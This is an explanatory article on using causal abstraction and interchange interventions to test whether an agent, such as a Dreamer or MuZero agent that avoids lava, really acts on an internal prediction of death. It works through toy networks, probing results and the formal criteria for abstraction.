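# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as tests of explanations for agent decisions

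## Agents with learned world models and the problem of explaining their choices

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal explanation is true of a complicated system. Researchers use it to test explanations of what neural networks do. For example, an agent (a program that chooses actions in an environment) is crossing a grid of tiles towards a reward. A lava tile lies straight ahead, and stepping on it would end the run. The agent turns aside, and an observer says it turned because it predicted that it would die.

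The remark could be literally true of some agents, because they contain a component that predicts whether the run will continue. But it could also be false of the same agents, because the network might turn in response to the colour orange while its prediction that the run will end has no effect on the action. The two cases can look exactly alike from outside.

### The parts of a world-model agent

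A world model is a network that has learned to predict how an environment responds to actions. An agent that has one can practise or plan on predicted experience as well as real experience. The Dreamer family is a well-documented example. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran the third version on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. It learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human play to copy. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to get diamonds from recorded data alone, according to *CausalDreamer* (2026).

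The encoder turns the current observation $x_t$, such as an image, into a compact code $z_t$. A second vector, $h_t$, carries memory. At each step the network computes it from the previous memory, code and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. Together $h_t$ and $z_t$ make up the latent state, the vector the agent uses to summarise what it has observed and to make predictions.

The transition model moves the latent state forward in time. It predicts the code $z_t$ from $h_t$ before the observation arrives, so it can run for many steps given only candidate actions. Small networks called heads make predictions from the latent state. One predicts the reward $r_t$, and another predicts the continue flag $c_t$, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. A decoder reconstructs the observation.

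The world model predicts death through the continue flag. A Minecraft episode ends when the player dies or after 36,000 steps, so a predicted flag of 0 well before the time limit amounts to a predicted death. The second version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), already had a head for predicting the end of an episode. When the agent learned from predicted trajectories, this head estimated the probability that the episode would end.

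Two further networks handle behaviour. The actor takes the latent state and gives probabilities over actions. The critic estimates the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come. Both learn from short trajectories that the world model generates, and for each step of a trajectory the training procedure computes a target:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big)$$

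Here $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, $\gamma = 0.997$ is the discount, and $\lambda$ weights the critic's estimate against the rest of the trajectory. When $c_t$ is 0, the bracketed term drops out, so the return includes nothing after the trajectory runs into lava. Training lowers the probability of actions whose returns fall short of the critic's estimate, so the actor learns to avoid lava. During actual play, the actor maps the latent state directly to an action. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this background planning and contrasts it with the approach of agents such as MuZero, which search through predicted futures when choosing an action.

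*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires the latent state to distinguish situations that differ in reward, value or what happens next. The relevant information may be spread over many coordinates, since the standard does not require a single internal variable that means "death". Hafner and colleagues switched off different training signals in turn and found that Dreamer's performance depends mostly on the decoder's reconstruction of observations. The latent state therefore also holds much information about the image on the screen, whether or not it is useful to the actor.

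### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, called its mechanism, that determines its value from the values of others. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) used such models to study small agents in grid worlds. One of their tasks needs only three variables.

At the start of a wide corridor the agent passes a floor tile, the cue $F$. Grass means that the reward lies at the left end of the T-shaped maze ahead, and sand means the right end. The agent sees only one tile around itself, so the cue is soon out of view. Halfway along, the agent is on one side of the corridor or the other; call that side $P$. It finishes at one of the two ends, $T$. Write side(grass) = left and side(sand) = right. Two causal models then suggest themselves. Both have $P$ = side($F$), and they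 differ in the mechanism for $T$:

- in the memory model, $T$ = side($F$);
- in the wall-following model, $T = P$.

As long as nobody disturbs the agent, $P$ and side($F$) have the same value and the two models make the same predictions.

A hard intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, cuts it off from its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism alone. In the standard notation, do($P$ = right) deletes the equation $P$ = side($F$) and puts $P$ = right in its place. After a grass cue, the memory model now predicts that the agent finishes on the left, and the wall-following model predicts the right. Déletang and colleagues carried out this intervention by pushing the agent to the opposite wall. They did it to one agent with an internal memory layer and one without, and estimated these probabilities from simulated runs:

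| Situation | Agent with memory layer | Agent without |
|---|---|---|
| Grass cue, no push: finishes left | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand cue, no push: finishes right | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass cue, pushed to the right: finishes left | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand cue, pushed to the left: finishes right | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The second agent had kept the cue in its own position, and the push wiped it out.

A counterfactual is about a run that has already happened. For example, if an agent saw grass, walked on the left and finished on the left, we can ask where it would have finished had it been on the right. To answer, we keep the cue and all the chance events of that run, change $P$, and recompute $T$. Déletang and colleagues could do this because their simulator is deterministic once the random seed is fixed, so an analyst can rewind a run and branch it. The observer's remark about lava is also a counterfactual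 claim. It is usually read as implying that the agent, on the same tile and facing the same lava, would have gone on if the prediction had been different.

### What behaviour leaves open

In the corridor, a push was enough because the suspected intermediate variable lay outside the agent. Changes to the environment can also expose an agent that relies on the wrong feature. In another maze experiment from the same report, one agent trained only on mazes where the type of floor always matched the location of the reward, while another trained on every combination. When floor and reward matched, both agents went left with probability 0.996 if the reward was on the left. When the experimenters moved the reward independently of the floor, that probability dropped to 0.536 for the first agent, close to chance, and stayed at 0.996 for the second. The equivalent test for lava would be to paint a harmless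 tile orange and see whether the agent still turns.

Such experiments are worth doing first, since they take little effort and need no access to the network. But they can separate two explanations only if some input makes the explanations disagree about the action. The Stanford AI Lab, in an introduction to causal abstraction, uses the example of a network that adds three numbers without error. One explanation is that it adds the first two numbers and then the third, and another is that it adds the last two and then the first. Both procedures give the same total for every input, so no input can decide between them, but changing the intermediate sum inside the network could. If the inputs were 1, 3 and 5 and the intermediate sum were set to 9, the first procedure would give 9 + 5 = 14 and the second 1 + 9 = 10. Similarly, an agent that turns because it predicts death and an agent that has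 a lava reflex and predicts death on the side may act the same on every input, yet respond differently if the prediction is changed directly.

Internal differences of this size do occur between trained agents that behave alike. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) had agents steer a hidden finite-state machine, a device with a handful of states that moves between them as symbols arrive. The agent saw the symbols, chose about half of them, and earned a reward if the machine ended in an accepting state. On nine tasks the agents fell visibly short of the best possible play, and their behaviour looked much the same on all nine. But a simple classifier that predicted the machine's state from the network's activations beat the accuracy of always guessing the most common state by only 0.03 on one task and by 0.65 on another.

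Even a world model that forecasts accurately may be wrong about what causes the outcomes. A planner has to compare what would happen under different actions, but the training data record only what did happen. If a hidden cause affects both the recorded actions and the outcomes, the model can fit the data by attributing the outcomes to the wrong variable. *Do-JEPA* (2026) points out that prediction error will not reveal this mistake. In its synthetic benchmark, the model with the lowest error had no representation of where an action takes effect. A world model could likewise forecast death near lava very well by relying on a feature that merely tends to accompany lava.

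### Decodable and used information

The next step is to look for the prediction of death inside the network. Researchers commonly use a probe, a small and usually linear model that they train to predict some property from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable, meaning that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract. This does not show that the network uses the information for a given output, which is true only if changing the information inside the network would change that output.

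The gap between what a latent state encodes and what the actor uses is easy to see in Dreamer, because its continue head is already a kind of probe. Training shapes the latent state so that the head can predict whether the episode will continue. A researcher who then decodes death from the latent state has mostly confirmed that the training worked. The actor receives the same latent state, but it need not respond to the directions the continue head uses.

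Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models of Atari games, IRIS and DIAMOND. In Breakout, a linear probe recovered the paddle's position from IRIS with an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The same probe did as well on the raw pixels, so this result is almost no evidence about what the network computes. The result for the ball's horizontal position is more informative, because the probe reached 0.85 on IRIS but did worse than guessing the average on raw pixels. Zhang also shifted IRIS's hidden states along the probe's directions and found that larger shifts changed the model's predictions more. This is some evidence that the model uses the probed information, but shifts in almost any direction to which the network is sensitive might have the same effect. A comparison with random directions would strengthen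 the evidence.

Even firm evidence there would concern the world model, not the agent's choices. According to Murphy, the policy in IRIS takes an image as input, so it does not use the hidden states that Zhang edited when it chooses an action. Liu and Chen (2026) also observe, in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, that a physical quantity may be decodable from a world model and still play no part in its transition dynamics.

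In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the model's activations into thousands of learned features and removed these in groups while the model judged statements true or false. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing features with a large weight only in the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. On statements that had played no part in choosing the features, the gap narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent, so the distinction holds but is less pronounced.

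Whether a model uses the information a probe finds may also depend on the task. Coconut trains a language model to reason through internal vectors instead of written steps, and earlier researchers had decoded what looked like a search through a graph from those vectors. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same pattern in a control model that lacked Coconut's recurrence. When they removed the vectors from Coconut altogether, its accuracy fell from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent on graph puzzles and from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent on arithmetic.

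Allchin ran a comparable test on reinforcement-learning agents, using an edit instead of a removal. On one task where the machine's state was easy to decode, Allchin changed the activations along the decoded direction and checked whether the agent switched to the action required in the new state. It did so in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the training run, against 4 to 7 per cent for random edits of the same size. Two of the five runs did no better than random. Allchin does not conclude that those two agents ignore the state. This caution seems right, because the edit may not have changed the state in the form that the policy uses.

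To test the remark about lava, one has to state what it implies about the inside of the network. Under causal abstraction, an explanation is a small causal model whose few variables correspond to parts of the network, and it is correct to the extent that it predicts the effects of changing those parts. The typical experiment is the interchange intervention, which copies the values of a part from one run into another. The Stanford AI Lab points out that a network with flawless behaviour can still fail this test.

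## Writing the explanation as a causal model that could be false

The observer who said that the agent turned aside because it predicted death made three claims about the inside of the network. The first is that some internal variable represents whether the agent would die if it went forward. The second is that the network computes this variable from the situation. The third is that the action depends on this variable, so that in at least some situations a different value would lead to a different action.

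An experiment can contradict these claims only once they are definite enough to write as a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) derives the arrows between the variables of such a model from its mechanisms. One variable is a direct cause of another if changing it while holding everything else fixed can change the other's value. Leaving out an arrow is therefore also a claim. If the mechanism for the action includes predicted death but not lava, the model implies that lava affects the action only through the prediction.

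Because the explanation includes an intermediate variable, it can be wrong about what happens inside the agent. Geiger and colleagues point out that a model whose inputs lead straight to its outputs can represent any behaviour. Such a model is true of every agent with that behaviour, however the agent works internally.

### The lava example

Suppose that three facts about the situation matter, each coded as 0 or 1:

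- $L$ = 1 if there is lava on the tile ahead;
- $S$ = 1 if the agent wears a suit that makes lava harmless;
- $K$ = 1 if a side path is open.

The explanation adds predicted death, $D$, and the action, $A$. Their mechanisms are:

$$D = L \text{ and not } S$$

$$A = \begin{cases} \text{forward} & \text{if } D = 0 \\ \text{detour} & \text{if } D = 1 \text{ and } K = 1 \\ \text{stop} & \text{if } D = 1 \text{ and } K = 0 \end{cases}$$

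The agent goes forward on six of the eight possible inputs. On the other two, where there is lava and it has no suit, it takes the detour or stops. $D$ stands for death *if the agent goes forward*, so $D$ can be 1 in a run where the agent predicts this death, turns aside and survives.

The explanation would be hard to test without the suit and the side path. If there were no suits, $D$ would always equal $L$, so no input could distinguish a prediction of death from a lava detector.

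Removing the side path would weaken the explanation more. The agent would have only two actions, forward and turn, and it would turn exactly when $D = 1$. The explanation would then hold of any agent with the same behaviour, even a lookup table from images to actions, because every agent has to select an action at some step. The lookup table's last step holds either "forward" or "turn". A researcher could label "turn" as $D = 1$ and copy the last step from one run into another, and the action would change as the explanation requires.

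With the side path in the model, this no longer works. Suppose the researcher copies the last step from a run that ended in a stop into a run where there is lava, no suit and an open side path. The lookup table stops, but according to the explanation it should take the detour, because $D$ is 1 in both runs and the side path is open in the second.

### Rival explanations of the same behaviour

Other causal models produce the same eight actions through a different intermediate variable. The table compares three of them with the predicted-death model. Its last row adds a ninth situation, in which a tile of thorns takes away most of the agent's reward but does not end the run.

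| Situation | Action | Predicted death | Lava detector | Stored choice | Forward has low value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lava | forward | 0 | 0 | forward | 0 |
| Lava, suit | forward | 0 | 1 | forward | 0 |
| Lava, no suit, side path open | detour | 1 | 1 | detour | 1 |
| Lava, no suit, no side path | stop | 1 | 1 | stop | 1 |
| Thorns, no lava, side path open | detour | 0 | 0 | detour | 1 |

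In the lava-detector model, the middle variable is $L$, and the network takes the suit into account later, when it picks the action. $L$ and $D$ differ when there is lava and the agent wears a suit, but the agent walks forward in that case under either model, so its ordinary behaviour is the same. A researcher can test which variable the network uses by copying its value from a run with lava and a suit into a run with lava, no suit and an open side path. If the variable is $D$, it changes from 1 to 0 and the agent walks into the lava. If it is $L$, it stays at 1 and the agent still takes the detour.

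In the stored-choice model, the variable already holds "forward", "detour" or "stop", and the rest of the network only carries it out. The inputs that separate it from $D$ are the two with lava and no suit, where $D$ is 1 both times but the choice depends on the side path. A network with two hidden units is enough to implement this rival:

$$u = \max(0,\ L - S + K - 1), \qquad w = \max(0,\ L - S - K)$$

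An agent that takes the detour if $u = 1$, stops if $w = 1$, and goes forward if both are 0 acts correctly on all eight inputs. A probe could also decode predicted death from the two units without error, because $u + w$ always equals $D$. But copying both units from a run without a side path into a run with one makes the agent stop where the death explanation requires a detour.

Low expected value is harder to tell apart from predicted death. A network might estimate that going forward is worth little without representing why. On the eight inputs, going forward is worth little exactly when it is deadly, so none of them separates the two variables. Thorns do separate them, because they lower the value of going forward without killing the agent. To cover thorns, the death explanation has to be extended slightly, so that the agent goes forward only if $D = 0$ and there are no thorns. A researcher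 can then copy the variable from a run with thorns into a run with a clear tile and an open side path. If the variable is $D$, its value is 0 in both runs and the agent goes forward. If it stands for low value, the agent takes the detour. A deadly tile with a large reward on it would also separate them, since $D$ would be 1 while the value of going forward was high.

This last rival is realistic. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained MuZero to predict rewards, values and a policy for each imagined step (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). MuZero has no output for the end of an episode, and its search does not treat terminal states differently. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that its search trees for the board game Gomoku included imagined positions from after the game was over. These became more common near the end of a game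 and in larger searches, and their predicted values still strongly favored one result. Such an agent could avoid lava because the forward branch has a low value, even if nothing inside the agent marks the run as over. Its hidden states might still carry that information, but its training does not require it.

The four models can each be right about a different part of the same network. A single network could detect lava, combine this with the suit to predict death, derive a low value from the prediction and then store a choice. The death explanation is false if no part of the network plays the role of $D$ between the inputs and the action. Even if a part passes this test, calling it a prediction of death takes further evidence, because a variable that means "forward is forbidden" could have the same two mechanisms.

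### Predictions made when acting and predictions made in training

An agent's design can rule out some explanations before any experiment, because a variable cannot influence an action that the network computes without it. The most important design feature is whether the agent uses its world model when choosing an action, as MuZero does, or only in training, as Dreamer does.

Murphy calls the first approach decision-time planning. The agent scores possible trajectories, takes the first action of the best one and then plans again. Suppose the lava agent works this way. Reaching the goal straight ahead is worth 10, reaching it by the side path 8, stopping 1 and dying 0. Let $c$ be the predicted continue flag after a step forward. Going forward then scores $10c$. If $c = 0$, forward scores 0, and the agent takes the side path if there is one and otherwise stops. If $c = 1$, forward scores 10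 and beats both alternatives. The planner therefore implements the death explanation with $D = 1 - c$, and changing $c$ in the imagined branch would change the action.

Real planners are more complicated. MuZero runs a tree search at every step, with 50 simulations in Atari games and 800 in board games, and favours the actions that the search visited most, but a policy network guides the search. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the search to a single simulation, which leaves the choice to the policy network alone, MuZero still played Atari well. They suggest that the policy had internalised the benefits of search. So a planner might turn away from lava because its policy network already favours turning, and changing the predicted outcome might not change its action.

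The score may also measure only distance from the goal, regardless of whether the agent dies. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) describes a planner that searches for actions whose predicted latent states are close to the latent state of a goal image. It executes the first few actions, then plans again. Such an agent may avoid lava only because the states it predicts after stepping into lava are far from the goal. In that case, "It predicted that it would not reach the goal" would be a better explanation of the turn.

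Dreamer imagines trajectories during learning but not during play. Hafner and colleagues state that the third version selects actions in the environment "without lookahead planning", and *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) gives pseudocode for the original version with the same division between learning and acting. So it is false to say that a standard Dreamer agent turned away from lava because it had just imagined stepping in and found that it would die, however accurate its world model is. Skilful play is not a sign of lookahead either. In *Dream to Control*, Dreamer averaged 823 on 20 control tasks, against 332 for PlaNet, an earlier agent that plans online with a similar world model.

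Dreamer's continue head does not supply $D$ during play either. It takes the current latent state and predicts whether the episode continues at this step. For an agent standing safely next to lava, the correct answer is 1. Predicting death after a step forward would require feeding the action "forward" into the transition model and applying the head to the resulting state. Dreamer does this in training but not during play. A researcher who wants to find $D$ in a Dreamer agent should therefore look in the latent state or in the actor's layers.

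Two versions of the observer's remark could still be true of Dreamer. The first is that the latent state or the actor contains a variable that works like $D$, and that the action depends on it. Interchange interventions can test this. The second is that the agent turns now because predicted deaths lowered the returns for stepping into lava during training. Copying activations during a run of the trained agent can't test this version. That would require training the agent again, for example with the continue flag held at 1, and seeing whether it still learned to turn.

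Dreamer 4, the newest version, makes it somewhat more plausible that predictions influence the action. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) attached its policy head directly to its world model. Before training on imagined trajectories, the policy and reward heads learn to predict the actions and rewards of the current step and the next eight, all from one internal vector. That vector therefore carries information about future rewards, which the policy head can access even when no rollout takes place. But the two heads run in parallel, and the predicted reward is not an input to the policy, so an experiment is again needed to find out whether the policy uses that information.

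Some agents built on Dreamer do use rollouts when they act. The agent in *Dream and Search to Control* (2020) searches ahead during exploration. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues, 2024) modifies the third version of Dreamer so that it generates short imagined trajectories before each action and uses them to adjust the memory vector $h_t$. The actor then works from the adjusted state, so the imagined future is a cause of the action. However, the adjustments are meant to reduce uncertainty in the predictions and do not take reward or survival into account, so we still could not conclude that the agent turned because it predicted death.

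An explanation of an agent's decision must therefore specify the controller as well as the world model. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) kept a pretrained world model frozen and replaced the search with an inverse-dynamics model, a network that learns which action leads from one state to another. Both controllers use the same world model, but an explanation in terms of imagined outcomes may be true for only one of them.

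An architecture diagram cannot rule out every form of planning. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually define decision-time planning as interaction with an explicit world model, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a definition without this requirement. An ordinary network might learn to evaluate future outcomes within its own layers. Dreamer's design rules out a rollout through the world model during play, but not the possibility that the actor has learned some lookahead of its own.

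### How fine the variables should be

Someone who writes down a causal model must also decide how finely to divide the values of its variables. Philosophers discuss this choice with an example from Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets sees a scarlet one and pecks. Yablo prefers to say that it pecked because the target was red, rather than because it was scarlet, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red.

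In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo says that one candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred with the first and without the second. For example, being red screens off being scarlet when another shade of red would have produced the same effect. A cause is proportional to its effect if it includes everything the effect needed and nothing extra.

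Suppose the agent also turns away from deep pits, as it does from lava. "It predicted death by lava" is then too narrow, because predicting death in a pit would have had the same effect. "It noticed something ahead" is too broad if the agent walks straight over flowers. "It predicted death" is about right as an explanation of why the agent did not go forward, but explaining why it took the detour instead of stopping also requires mentioning the open side path.

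*Proportionality* (2021) treats the narrow claim as less helpful but not false. It reports an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober that if $Y$ is 6 both when $X$ is 3 and when $X$ is 22, it would be odd to deny that $X = 3$ caused $Y = 6$ just because 22 would have done as well. *Proportionality* accepts this. It counts a claim as false if it asserts a dependence that does not exist, as when someone says that the pigeon pecks at any coloured target. The claim about scarlet instead leaves out a dependence that does exist, because it does not mention other reds. That omission is a matter of degree and does not make the claim false.

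This view seems right for explanations of networks. A model with separate variables for death by lava and death in a pit could be correct even if the agent treats both alike, though it would be more detailed than necessary. A model in which the agent turns away from anything ahead would be wrong, and a single trial in which the agent doesn't turn away from a flower could show this.

Yablo's larger purpose was to answer the argument that mental states cause nothing because the brain states beneath them already guarantee the behaviour. The same argument can be made against $D$, since the network's activations already determine the action. Yablo replies that a mental state relates to a brain state roughly as red relates to scarlet, and is often the more proportional cause. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that proportionality does not answer the argument. Tests on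 networks can go ahead without settling this dispute. Geiger and colleagues grant that the low-level causal facts about a network are already known, and ask when a simpler model is faithful to them.

The planner from earlier shows how a poor choice of values for a variable can make an explanation fail. Suppose it predicts death with probability $p$, so going forward scores $10(1 - p)$. The detour, worth 8, is better than going forward when $p$ is above 0.2. Stopping, worth 1, is better than going forward only when $p$ is above 0.9. At $p = 0.5$, the agent takes the detour if the side path is open and walks forward if it is not. A two-valued $D$ cannot account for this, because it would have to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second even though $p$ is the same in both. Three values are enough, one each for $p$ below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.9, and above 0.9. Treating all probabilities within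 a band as one value, which Geiger and colleagues call a value merge, loses no information that affects the action. In the lava example, the suit determines whether lava is deadly, so $p$ is always 0 or 1 and two values are enough.

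## The conditions under which a causal model abstracts a network

The death explanation has five variables, while even a small agent's network has thousands. To call the explanation true of the network, we need a way to translate between the two and a condition that the translation must meet. Roughly, if we change something inside the network, let it run, and translate the outcome into the terms of the explanation, we should get the same result as if we had translated the change first and worked out its effect from the explanation alone.

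### The criterion

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the low-level model, which is the network treated as a causal model whose variables are its activations. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the high-level model, which is the explanation. (The script letter keeps $\mathcal{L}$ apart from $L$, the variable for lava.) The criterion uses four more pieces of notation:

- $i$ is an intervention that sets some of the network's variables to chosen values, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network with that intervention in force. Giving the network an input counts as an intervention on its input units.
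- $\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)$ is the full list of values that the network's variables then take.
- $\tau$, the state map, turns such a list into a value for every variable of the explanation.
- $\omega$, the intervention map, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the explanation.

The explanation is an exact transformation of the network if

$$\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

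for every permitted intervention $i$.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) introduced this relation for probabilistic models, so its equation sets two probability distributions equal. Geiger and colleagues drop the probabilities because the networks they study are deterministic.

The intervention map must meet two further conditions. Every intervention on the explanation needs at least one counterpart in the network, so that "set $D$ to 0" always describes something an experimenter could do. The map must also preserve order. If one intervention includes everything another does, its translation must include everything the other's translation does. For example, an experimenter might show the network lava and then also change an activation. In the explanation, the second step may add a change to $D$, but it must not undo the lava. Rubenstein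 and colleagues show that without this condition, an untouched system could correspond to a high-level model in which someone has intervened.

Their example of a failed translation comes from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but diet experiments disagreed about whether raising it did harm. Total cholesterol is the sum of harmful LDL and protective HDL, so two diets can raise it by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. Because raising total cholesterol has no single effect, a causal model that uses only the total is not an exact transformation of one that represents LDL and HDL separately.

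### Why the first definition was too weak

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that exact transformation can hold between models that describe different causal facts. Suppose that models A and B each contain two switches. Switch 1 controls switch 2 in A, but the switches are independent in B. The only permitted intervention on A is to set switch 1, and the only one on B is to set both switches to the same position. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, because the two switches always end up in the same position. Similarly, an intervention that sets an agent's prediction of death and its turn together could appear to confirm that the prediction causes the turn.

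The trick works because the definition lets us choose $\omega$ independently of $\tau$, whereas Beckers and Halpern derive $\omega$ from $\tau$. Setting some of the network's variables leaves a range of network states possible, and $\tau$ translates each of them into a state of the explanation. If the translations are exactly the states in which $D = 0$ and the other variables can take any value, the intervention corresponds to setting $D$ to 0. If no setting of the explanation's variables matches the translations in this way, the intervention has no counterpart. In the example, $\tau$ leaves the positions of the switches as they are. Setting switch 1 in A can then correspond only to setting switch 1 in B, where switch 2 doesn't change with it, so the false equivalence disappears.

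They also require $\tau$ to reach every state of the high-level model, because otherwise that model could contain details with no counterpart in the low-level model.

### Constructive abstraction

Work on neural networks mostly uses a stricter relation, which Beckers and Halpern call constructive abstraction. Each variable $X$ of the explanation has a cell $\Pi_X$, a set of network variables that overlaps with no other cell. A map $\pi_X$ turns the activations in that cell into a value of $X$. Any leftover network variables go into a separate cell that has no counterpart in the explanation. The cells and their maps make up the alignment, which determines $\tau$ and $\omega$. $\tau$ applies each map to its own cell, and $\omega$ is defined only for interventions that set whole cells.

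*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies this relation to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The paper points out that an abstraction can have far fewer arrows than the network. Every unit in one layer may feed every unit in the next, but the abstraction can leave out the connections that don't affect the values that matter to the explanation.

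Any alignment breaks down into three operations, as Geiger and colleagues prove:

- Marginalisation removes variables and connects their causes directly to their effects.
- Variable merge treats several variables as one, whose value is the list of their values.
- Value merge treats several values of a variable as the same value.

Merging values can lose information that matters. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, describe a study of how restaurant dishes affect body mass. The study records grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein, and a scientist wants to replace all three with calories, at 4 per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 per gram of fat. Nine grams of carbohydrate then have the same value as four grams of fat, 36 calories. The replacement is sound only if dishes with equal calories have equal effects on body mass.

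### Two networks for the lava example

The first network has two hidden units, followed by two output units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(L - S), \qquad h_2 = K$$

$$u = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1), \qquad w = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. As before, the agent takes the detour if $u = 1$, stops if $w = 1$ and goes forward if both are 0.

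We align $D$ with $h_1$, the action $A$ with the pair $u, w$, and each input with itself. $h_2$ goes into the leftover cell. On the eight ordinary inputs, $h_1$ is 1 exactly when there is lava and the agent has no suit, so it matches the value that the explanation gives to $D$. The table shows what happens when an experimenter sets $h_1$ directly.

| $h_1$ set to | Side path $K$ | $u$ | $w$ | Network's action | Action in the explanation |
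|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | forward | forward |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | forward | forward |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | stop | stop |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | detour | detour |

The table omits $L$ and $S$ because they affect the action only through $h_1$ in the network and only through $D$ in the explanation. The two models agree in every case, so the death explanation is an exact abstraction of this network.

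The second network produces the same eight actions, but its hidden units only copy the inputs:

$$g_1 = L, \qquad g_2 = S, \qquad g_3 = K$$

$$u = \text{ReLU}(g_1 - g_2 + g_3 - 1), \qquad w = \text{ReLU}(g_1 - g_2 - g_3)$$

Suppose we align $D$ with $g_1$. When there is lava and the agent has no suit, $g_1 = 1$ and $D = 1$. When the agent wears a suit, $g_1$ is still 1 but $D = 0$. The alignment fails because $\pi_D$ would have to map the same activation to both values, which no function can do. Aligning $D$ with $g_2$ also fails, since $g_2 = 0$ both when there is deadly lava ($D = 1$) and when the tile is clear ($D = 0$).

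Aligning $D$ with $g_1$ and $g_2$ together does work. Let $\pi_D$ map the pair $(1, 0)$ to 1 and the pairs $(0, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ to 0. For the pairs mapped to 0, $g_1 - g_2$ is 0 or −1, so $u$ and $w$ are both zero whether or not there is a side path. The agent therefore goes forward whenever $D = 0$. When $D = 1$, it takes the detour or stops, depending on $g_3$. The death explanation is again an exact abstraction.

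This second success is much weaker evidence that the agent predicts death, because the map $\pi_D$, which we wrote, combines the lava with the suit, and no hidden unit does. Copying $g_1$ and $g_2$ from another run has the same effect as showing the agent the lava and suit from that run and the side path from its current one. Any agent that behaves correctly on the eight inputs will therefore pass this test at a layer that merely copies the inputs, whichever of the rival explanations is true of it. Correct behaviour does not guarantee that the agent has a single unit like $h_1$, which merges the three safe combinations of lava and suit into one value. A claim of abstraction should therefore come with its alignment, so that others can see how much of the computation the maps perform.

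### The permitted interventions are part of the claim

Whether an explanation abstracts a network depends on which interventions are permitted. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, whose votes depend on two advertisements. A simpler model keeps only the number of yes votes in each group. It abstracts the full model if the only permitted interventions are to run or withhold the advertisements. If someone can also change one person's vote, the simpler model has no matching intervention, because the group's total also depends on the other 32 votes.

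In the first lava network, the alignment covers only the values 0 and 1 for $h_1$, which are the values that ordinary inputs produce. Setting $h_1$ to 3 while the side path is open gives $u = 3$ and $w = 2$, which don't correspond to any action. This would refute a stronger version of the death explanation, on which any positive value of $h_1$ means predicted death, but it doesn't refute the version we stated.

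The criterion is too easy to meet when too few interventions are permitted. In the stored-choice network from the previous section, $u + w$ equals $D$ on all eight inputs. If experimenters may set only the inputs, a state map that computes $D$ as $u + w$ satisfies the 2017 definition, even though no separate variable in the network plays the role of $D$. Experimenters can detect the mismatch only if they may also change $u$ and $w$.

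Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with an example that has the same weakness. Their network returns the larger of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It computes $y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $y_3 = x_1 + x_2$, and outputs half the sum of the three. They marginalise $y_3$, merge $y_1$ and $y_2$, and reduce the merged variable to a single bit that records whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$. The resulting explanation is that the network checks which number is larger and returns that one.

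They present this as a constructive abstraction, but the explanation is exact for interventions on the inputs and not for interventions on the merged variable. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, and we copy $y_1$ and $y_2$ from a run with inputs 5 and 2. Now $y_1 = 3$ and $y_2 = 0$, while $y_3$ is still 3, so the network outputs 3. According to the explanation, the copied bit should make it return the first number, which is 1. The outputs differ because the value merge discards the size of the difference between the inputs, which the network uses.

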